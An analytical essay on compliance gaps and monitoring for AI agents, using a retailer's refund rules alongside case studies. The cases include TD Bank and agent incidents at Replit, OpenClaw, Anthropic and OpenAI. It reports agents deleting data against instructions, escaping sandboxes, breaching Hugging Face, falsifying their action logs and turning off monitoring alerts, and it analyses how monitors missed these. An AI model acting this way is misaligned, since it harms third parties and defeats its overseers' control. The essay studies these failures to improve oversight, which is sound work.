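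Some of the accusations are much worse than fraud. CBS News interviewed a Maryland high-school pupil whom Meta accused of sexually exploiting a minor. She said she mostly posted her artwork, and neither she nor her mother could get a reply from a person. Another Maryland family faced the same accusation over an account about dogs. Meta apologised to them and admitted the mistake only after the television station got involved.

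Meta responds that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. These are reasonable points about the first decision, if the figures are right. But if people would have wrongly banned 100,000 accounts, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave 87,000, and Meta hasn't said how many accounts are wrongly banned. The figures also don't measure how many wrongful bans are corrected on appeal. If the model that reviews the appeal resembles the one that issued the ban and sees the same evidence, it will tend to repeat the mistake.

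In one of the cases, hackers seized the accounts of a New York community group, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. A reviewer could not have discovered the hack from the posts alone, and would have had to check the login history and listen to the owner, who sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff individually. Meta restored the accounts after the Times intervened. Reporters pick striking cases, so these examples don't establish what share of bans are wrong, but they do show that Meta could correct an error once a person looked at it.

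In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain about such decisions free of charge for at least six months. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, careful and non-arbitrary way, and reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

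The couple in Portugal should have these rights. If Meta's software rejected their appeal with no qualified person supervising, Meta broke the rule. But the article doesn't require a person to read each complaint. A platform might argue that one employee who checks a sample from a thousand automated refusals is supervising all of them. That would meet the purpose of the rule only if the employee could overturn any of the thousand and a user could get their case into the sample.

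Article 20 covers services that spread users' posts to the public, so it probably doesn't apply to a private chat with the retailer's agent. The retailer should offer an appeal anyway. An employee who took no part in the first decision should review the stored case and the customer's new evidence, and answer within two working days. With 20,000 conversations a day, the retailer can promise this for closed accounts and refused refunds, but not for every complaint about tone.

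OpenAI also lets users appeal bans and says it reviews those appeals, but does not specify that a person does so. A successful appeal does not undo a police referral. If a reviewer finds that a threat came from a hacked account or was a passage from a novel, the operator should send that finding to every authority that received the original report. The operator can trace those authorities through the case number, provided that someone recorded who received the report.

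## Rules that exist on paper but not in the system

The retailer's traceability table lists a check for every rule, but changing the software doesn't update the table. An operator can therefore have a complete table and still have rules that nothing enforces. These gaps take eight common forms.

| Gap | Usual cause | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | A new product or rule arrives and nobody builds a check | The table names a document or a training course where a check should be |
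| A rule only in the prompt | Adding a sentence is quicker than changing code | The agent still has permission to do what the sentence forbids |
| A check on some routes only | Another team adds a second way to do the same thing | An outside ledger lists more actions than the log |
| Exceptions broad enough to cancel the rule | Staff get tired of requests | Most of the cases the rule was written for leave through an exception |
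| A check switched off for testing and not replaced | Nobody sets a date to switch it back on | The check's latest verdict is weeks old |
| An outdated rule version | The owner updates the policy but not the software | New log entries cite an old version |
| Records that raise no alert | Engineers store logs only for later investigations | Old logs contain breaches that nobody knew about |
| Alerts that have no owner | Alerts go to a shared inbox, or to someone who thinks a colleague reads them | Alerts stay unopened, or people close them without a reason |

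### Coverage and compliance

Suppose the retailer issues refunds in three ways. The chat agent issues 60% of them, an agent that answers email issues 25%, and a bulk script issues the other 15%. The warehouse team runs the script when it has to repay many customers at once, for instance after a supplier cancels a delivery. Both agents send their refunds through the gate for Rule A, but the script calls the payment provider directly.

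Coverage is the share of actions that pass through a check:

coverage = refunds that passed through the gate ÷ all refunds = (60 + 25) ÷ 100 = 85%

The retailer's dashboard shows 100% because it calculates the percentage of logged refunds that comply, and only the gate writes refund records. In a week with 1,000 refunds, the log has 850 entries, all compliant. The script's 150 refunds aren't in the log, so the dashboard would show 100% even if every one of them broke Rule A.

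Even 85% may be too flattering, because Rule A is about large refunds and the script may send more of those.

| Route | Refunds in a week | Above $500 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 600 | 24 | Yes |
| Email | 250 | 10 | Yes |
| Bulk script | 150 | 60 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 94 | |

Only 34 of the 94 large refunds that needed a person's approval passed through the gate, so its coverage was 36%. The other 60 broke the rule by going out without approval, but the dashboard showed full compliance that week.

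If the retailer took the total from the payment provider's ledger, the dashboard could show "34 of 94 large refunds checked, no breach among the 34". The retailer can also look for routes that bypass the gate before any money moves, by listing every program and person with a key to the payment provider. The script would be on that list. The retailer should then send the script's refunds through the gate and cancel the script's key.

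AI developers have similar gaps in their own monitoring. OpenAI did not monitor some of its research workloads. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not confirm part of its account of one incident because it had no monitoring record. At the time of the report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

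### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

US law requires banks to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and to report suspicious ones. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break these rules. It had written policies, a qualified officer in charge and software that raised alerts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted, says parts of its anti-money-laundering programme "appeared adequate on paper".

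But from 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024, the software did not monitor more than 14.6 billion of the bank's transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion. These made up 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The department's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, gives the same 92% and the same period. The two percentages differ because the monitored transactions were larger on average. The figures imply an average of about $5,000 for a monitored transaction and $1,250 for an unmonitored one.

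Most of this gap came from types of payment that the software didn't monitor. After about 2011, these included most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments between US banks. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, adds that the software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transactions. TD neither admits nor denies the parts of that order that go beyond its guilty plea.

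Many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk, so the 92% doesn't measure how much criminal money the bank missed. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The Department of Justice put the total US penalties at about $3 billion.

TD also began to offer Zelle, an app for payments between individuals, in April 2017, and for almost three years its monitoring software screened none of those payments. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle to two existing checks, which flagged a personal customer who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped each personal customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so the checks could hardly ever flag anyone. In July 2021 its executives nevertheless told a regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle, and cited those two checks.

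A traceability table that listed those checks in the Zelle row would have been accurate but useless. An operator can find this kind of error on paper by working out the smallest case that would trigger a check, then seeing whether the system allows a case that large.

### Instructions that only the model had

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service for writing and running code, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database despite his instructions. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates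 a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent's directives included "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and the agent's explanation of its motives is weak evidence. Even without that explanation, it is clear that the freeze was only an instruction, because the agent still had permission to delete the database. If Lemkin or Replit had withdrawn that permission during the freeze, the command would have failed.

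An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to save space, and by her account the instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting her email.

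Yue sent four messages in four minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the computer and stopped it there, in an account Willison also quotes. Her rule and her stop command both depended on the model acting on a message, a weakness that stopping the agent at the computer did not share.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she adds that she may have missed an instruction in the agent's files telling it to be proactive, though she had not worked that part out. Either way, read-only access to the inbox would have protected her email until she approved the deletions. Her small test could not have revealed the problem because it never filled the agent's memory.

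In the third case, the agent had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the sandbox should have blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a way past it and found one.

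OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it. Several later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An operator can't take back such a disclosure, so a rule against it needs a check that runs before the action.

This incident and others led OpenAI to pause internal use of the model. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI did this evaluation itself and gives no figures.

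An operator can check for this gap before anything goes wrong by comparing what each agent's prompt forbids with what its credentials allow. This comparison would have immediately shown Lemkin and Yue the problem. OpenAI had already tried to remove the permission, so it needed to test whether the restriction worked.

### Exceptions, pauses and old versions

Suppose the refunds desk falls behind in December, and the head of finance exempts customers who have held an account for more than a year from the gate. Those customers might receive 70% of the refunds above $500. The gate would then hold only the other 30%, and the log would show the exempted refunds as compliant because an exception permitted them. A thief who takes over an old account would also be exempt.

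OpenAI's users made exceptions of this kind for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues mention users who allowed every command beginning with "python", and a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with its safeguards off. That one line made the user's other restrictions largely ineffective. The retailer should give each exception a name, an owner and an end date, and count the refunds it lets through. If an exception lets through more large refunds than the gate holds, the head of finance has in effect changed the rule and should reword it to match.

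A pause can last longer than an exception. Around 2011, TD Bank took several checks on large cash transactions offline so that it could test and adjust their thresholds. It did neither, and the checks stayed off until late 2022. During those years, two of the laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that the missing checks might have flagged. FinCEN also describes a wider pause, when the bank stopped changing its checks during a software upgrade. The bank expected to finish the upgrade in October 2017 but finished in December 2019. By then it was considering a different system, and it soon paused changes again.

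The retailer can avoid this by making every switch-off temporary. An engineer who needs to disable the gate for a load test would get two hours. The gate would then come back on unless the engineer renewed the pause and gave a reason. The engineer should also state what protects the money while the gate is off. If nothing does, the retailer should hold all large refunds until the test ends.

Outdated versions of a rule are harder to notice because the check still runs and raises alerts. TD Bank kept a regularly updated list of high-risk countries, but its software effectively monitored only a shorter list of especially risky ones. After 2013, the bank changed that shorter list only to remove countries from some checks. The Dominican Republic and Jamaica were still missing from it in December 2023, although staff had repeatedly spotted suspicious cash withdrawals there.

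An auditor who asked TD for its list of high-risk countries could have received a current document that the software did not use. The auditor would do better to ask for the version that produced yesterday's verdicts. At the retailer, a short program could compare the version number in each new log entry with the one in the approved policy and alert the rule's owner when they differ.

### Evidence that nobody acted on

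On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

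The transcripts contained evidence of all three incidents, the earliest from April, but Anthropic did not begin to look until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By the next day, it had found all three in a review of 141,006 runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A later Anthropic assessment describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

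Anthropic had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

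The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic describes its search as proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained. But Anthropic began the search because of another company's disclosure, so the objection still holds.

Anthropic has since added a live monitor that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wants staff and partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the incidents. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. Anthropic relied on the same reasoning in July to explain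 what its models believed, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims.

The company also changed the wording of its limits from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the old one only described the environment and gave the model no rule to follow if the description was wrong. The retailer should likewise instruct its agent not to issue large refunds without approval, instead of stating in the prompt that the system makes them impossible.

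An alert needs a reviewer who knows they are responsible for it. Throughout 2020, the officer in charge of TD Bank's US programme received reports on unusual cash activity. The February report named two companies that had bought $8.5 million in official bank cheques, nearly all with cash. The companies belonged to a laundering network that moved about $474 million through the bank. The officer was the only recipient of the reports, but she said she did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too. FinCEN found that her only comment on the reports in this period was a request to receive them quarterly instead of monthly, and that nobody checked whether anyone reviewed them.

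An owner who reads every alert can still close some that should stay open. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The retailer could get second opinions on closed alerts, as it already does for refund decisions.

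### Why organisations miss these gaps

At the retailer, the head of finance owns Rule A, engineers own the payment code, the warehouse team wrote the bulk script, and a data team runs the dashboard. Each of them can truthfully report that their own part works, but nobody is responsible for asking whether the script should pass through the gate.

TD Bank divided responsibility in a similar way. The officer in charge of the US programme believed that problems with its technology were outside her supervision, because the technology group reported directly to her superior. FinCEN calls this a "siloed governance structure". In Anthropic's case, responsibility was split between two companies, either of which could have checked the internet connection. The retailer can make one person responsible for a rule on every route, including those in other teams' software. It can also require teams to get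 that person's agreement before they add a new way to pay customers.

The other reason is that a quiet system looks like a compliant one. How much silence reveals depends on how many alerts a working check would raise. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a check isn't running, and then a month passes with no alerts. If a working check would raise three alerts a month on average, and they arrive independently, silence would occur by chance in only 5% of months. The chance that the check isn't running rises to 83%:

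0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

If a working check would raise only one alert every ten months, it would raise none in 90% of months. The same calculation then gives 22%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing from a month without alerts. The retailer should therefore send an alert when a check that usually raises many alerts stops raising them. For rare events, it has to test the check deliberately.

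Some organisations know about a gap and leave it open, as TD Bank did. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH transfers, largely because it did not monitor them, but an executive rejected a staff proposal to start monitoring them. Other employees raised the gap in 2019 and 2020 without success. Senior executives expected budgets to stay flat, and every new check would have produced alerts that the bank had to pay someone to read. Between 2014 and 2022 the bank added no checks and removed at least nine. Managers whose costs rise with the number of alerts have a reason to prefer checks that never fire, so the person who can close a gap needs a budget for the alerts that follow. If that person refuses to close it, the record should include their name and reason.

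### Rules left to training and judgement

Some rules are left unchecked for good reasons. The retailer might have a rule that its agent shouldn't press hesitant customers to buy. There is no exact test for pressure, a reviewing model would flag many harmless conversations, and one pushy message does little damage when the customer can return the goods. An agent also meets situations that no rule covers, where the operator can rely only on the agent's training. Anthropic says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

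Trębacz and colleagues likewise note that even when a user removes every restriction on Codex, the model still has its training to obey policy.

Training changes behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but 30% would still be far too high for any rule meant to prevent injuries or break-ins to strangers' computers. In one of the real incidents, a model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

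So an operator can reasonably leave a rule to judgement if a single breach does little harm, someone can put it right afterwards, and a check would cost more than it saves. Rule A fails this test because the money is hard to recover, and Rule B fails it because people get hurt. The danger is that a rule left to judgement on purpose looks the same in a policy document as one that somebody forgot to build. The retailer can tell them apart by giving the deliberate ones their own entry in the traceability table:

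| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent does not press a hesitant customer to buy |
| Status | Left to judgement: no check on individual conversations |
| Where it applies | System prompt, version 27, and the developer's training |
| Reason | No exact test; one breach does little harm; customers can return goods |
| Evidence | A supervisor reads 50 random sales conversations a month |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
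| Reconsider | Every six months, or when more than three of the 50 break the rule |

The dashboard should show this rule as "not checked", with the latest sample result beside it, and leave the rule out of any compliance percentage. Someone should reread the reason for not checking it whenever the business changes. If the retailer started selling five-year credit agreements through the chat, one pushy message could cost a customer thousands of dollars, and the rule would need a check.

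## Alerts that did not stop the activity: OpenAI in 2026

Activity can continue even after a check detects a problem and an alert reaches the right staff. The best-documented case is a set of tests that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents worked through a benchmark called ExploitGym in sandboxes without direct internet access. Without human instruction, hundreds of them left the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour in late May and had investigated it twice before the intrusion.

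### What staff saw and what they decided

The table follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What they saw | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not published |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | A security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Let the test continue |
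| 5 July | An outage of a shared service, and signs that agents had taken control of it | A monitoring system, then incident responders | Take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | No new alert | – | Restart the cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
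| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual use of internal accounts | A security monitoring tool, then incident responders | Investigate, and begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |

In May, OpenAI was training several research models, including the one that later led the intrusion. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. A team noticed this, but OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whom it told.

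The decision of 27 June matters most because the responders understood much of what they saw. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Hostile traffic may have seemed normal in a test where agents are told to attack software, but OpenAI's own network was not an assigned target. The agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before the alert. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage.

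This time the responders acted quickly. They took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. They also told the software's developer about the flaw. But these fixes didn't address why agents meant to be isolated were cooperating. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although its on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

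In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) date the earliest of the restarted runs they examined to about 21:00 on 7 July. About three hours later, by 00:06 on 8 July, an agent had reached the public internet. Agents set up a new message board later that day. The rebuild had deleted their old messages but couldn't change what the research model had learned in training.

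The alert of 19 July led staff to stop the tests, but they began doing so only five hours and 34 minutes later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. To be able to stop a model, an operator needs a current list of every place the model runs.

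### Where the path failed

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and could have recognised the agents' intentions. The company confirms in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the tests involved. It had focused them more on internal coding work, including the sessions covered by its coding-agent monitor, than on research workloads. The security tools could detect a network scan or a strange login, but not an agent's reason for it.

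OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it did this intentionally to measure the models' full abilities. A classifier that refuses hacking requests would have spoiled that measurement. But a monitor that only reads the agents' work and alerts staff would not have changed the agents' scores, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

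OpenAI's later experiments suggest how much the missing safeguards mattered. With the software and system prompt that customers get in Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They support requiring an engineer who switches off a gate to state what protects the money in the meantime, as suggested for the retailer's load test.

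No one collected what staff knew in one place. A team knew about the message board in May and the on-call staff knew about it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories for safety or security incidents. A security responder who finds a flaw can close the case by fixing it, while an alignment researcher would also ask why the agents went looking for one. The case needed a single record that both could see and someone assigned to ask the researcher's question before the tests restarted.

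It also seems to have been unclear who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against stopping it because they considered that unnecessary, but does not say whom they advised or who could have overruled them. It has since promised to clarify who may pause a run and who may approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew. The run also continued by default, so nobody had to sign a decision to continue it.

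OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either statement. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI responded on 5 July and the intrusion still followed within a week. Preventing it probably required keeping the tests off until OpenAI understood the agents' behaviour.

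### The new protocol, in force and planned

In August OpenAI described a new route from its monitors to a person:

1. A monitor examines an agent's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around security.
2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after the concerning activity surfaces.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They may end the experiment.
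4. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI had put only part of the protocol into force by 26 August:

| Part | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests that use tools | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI was still extending it to other workloads |
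| Notification within 30 minutes | In force, as a goal |
| Round-the-clock page for the most severe alerts | In force |
| Pause if staff can't show that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation of staff |
| Automatic stop if paged staff don't answer | In development |
| Tools to stop a whole type of test across the company | In development |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | In development |
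| Named teams, and decision rights to pause, isolate, notify and restart | Planned |
| Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases | Eventual aim |

The technical report lists several of the unfinished parts under the heading "Changes made", so a reader skimming it could easily count them as complete. The distinction matters most for unanswered pages, because in August OpenAI did not yet have a system to stop the run when paged staff didn't respond.

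The pause rule is still an improvement. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, which they did not need in June. If the alert of 19 July had counted as severe and paged someone at 12:03, the agents should have been on hold by 12:33, more than two hours before they read the stored secrets.

It's less certain that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. That alert was true, because the agents were scanning the network. But the staff apparently judged the scanning acceptable, and someone who thinks an activity is acceptable may also call an alert about it false. The severity levels could remove this ambiguity by listing behaviour that requires a pause whatever the responder thinks of it, but OpenAI was still writing them.

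The retailer can avoid the same ambiguity by defining a false alert for each rule. Under Rule A, an alert about an unapproved refund would be false only if the refunds on the order totaled $500 or less or had a valid approval. An employee who considers the refund harmless would still have to hold it and ask for approval.

An agent can also keep acting during both 30-minute periods, which together allow an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and the monitor may need longer to notice anything. An hour would have been short enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. More capable agents may be faster.

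### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It later tested this by replaying the recorded activity with the new safeguards on. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

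The claim is plausible, partly because the agents were open in their reasoning. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised.

There were also many agents to catch. More than 50 had joined the new message board within a few hours. If a monitor recognised only one offending agent in ten, and its misses were independent, the chance that it would flag at least one of 50 would be

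1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

The same monitor would miss an agent acting alone nine times out of ten, so even a replay that goes perfectly may reveal little about how the monitor would perform in a smaller incident.

During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring of past runs to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It doesn't specify how much of that improvement went into the monitor it now uses. A check adjusted in response to a case should be expected to catch that case, but its recall on unfamiliar behaviour could be much lower.

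OpenAI also does not give a false-alarm rate. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents whose job was to attack software, so much of their legitimate work would look suspicious. If 0.5% of 30,000 agents triggered a false alarm, there would be 150 false alarms.

The replay's starting point is also uncertain. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent first reached the internet about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data. The warning of "more than 30 hours" seems to refer to a later escape, on the night of 9 July. It isn't clear whether the monitor would have flagged the earlier access.

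Even paging staff promptly might not have stopped the activity. The staff who read the 27 June alert correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI lacked a useful check in July, but it can't show what the people who received the alert would have done.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems that may misbehave. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

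None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents saw no way to report anything, and one decided that reporting was not its task. An operator could easily give its agents a simple way to alert staff, but so few agents considered reporting that the operator shouldn't count on many reports.

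The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. They also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

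OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, writing that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be right if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither publication explains the difference. The attempts are another reason to keep logs where agents can't write to them. The investigators found no agents trying to disguise their written reasoning, which helps explain why a monitor that reads that reasoning would have done well in this case.

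The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This excluded the observation in May and the slow response on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans for improvement. Wijk and colleagues offer no independent judgement on why the staff let the run continue in June, or on whether the new protocol is sound.

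They also depended on OpenAI for their data, and the company could redact non-public information. Their first transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later supplied enough to cover just over 90%. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad findings on the agents' behaviour are better supported than the exact counts.

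### The protocol in use since August

A real incident tested the protocol within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the access, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The response was much faster than in the summer, when agents had repeatedly reached the internet without OpenAI's leaders understanding what was happening.

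Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, staff exceeded their 30-minute limit by about two hours.

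Automation may have made the decision harder. When a system normally stops dangerous runs by itself, staff can mistake a run that is still going for one that the system has classified as safe. The system should therefore report whether an automatic stop worked. If the stop fails, the alert should include an instruction for the reviewer to stop the run by hand.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and monitoring had not rated all of them as severely as expected. Mediafax adds that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI had sometimes taken this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service. But the rule prohibited the access whether or not the agent learned anything, so the check should have tested whether a request left the sandbox.

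OpenAI responded much more strongly afterwards than it had in July. It abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had tested the fix. In July it had restarted its cybersecurity tests the day after rebuilding the shared service. The staff on duty were still slow to stop a single run, though OpenAI's leaders are evidently willing to halt expensive work.

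Business Today reports that OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs (which train a model by rewarding results) and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex. That would close the gap that left the July tests unmonitored. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

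OpenAI has been slower to tell affected organisations about incidents than to detect new ones. An agent gained unauthorised access to the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, while reviewing past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. It had published its protocol 15 days before informing the government, so most of the delay came before the protocol. The company has since notified dozens of other organisations and expects its review to take several months. In August, it had still to assign some decision rights, including the right to decide when to notify affected organisations.

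## Testing the whole path

An auditor of company accounts wants to know whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout the period under review. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, treats these questions separately. A control is well designed if it could prevent or detect a serious error when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the people who operate it have that authority and competence. OpenAI's automatic stop for training runs may have been well designed, but it did not operate on 20 September.

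The reports that service companies give their customers make the same distinction. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains that a Type 1 report examines the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, typically six to 12 months. The retailer should ask its payment provider for a Type 2 report, because a Type 1 report could accurately describe a control that someone switched off the following week.

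The retailer needs both kinds of evidence for its own rules.

| | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | The payment code holds a refund of $500.01, and the refunds desk has the authority to refuse it | Every large refund in the payment provider's ledger from January to June has a matching approval |
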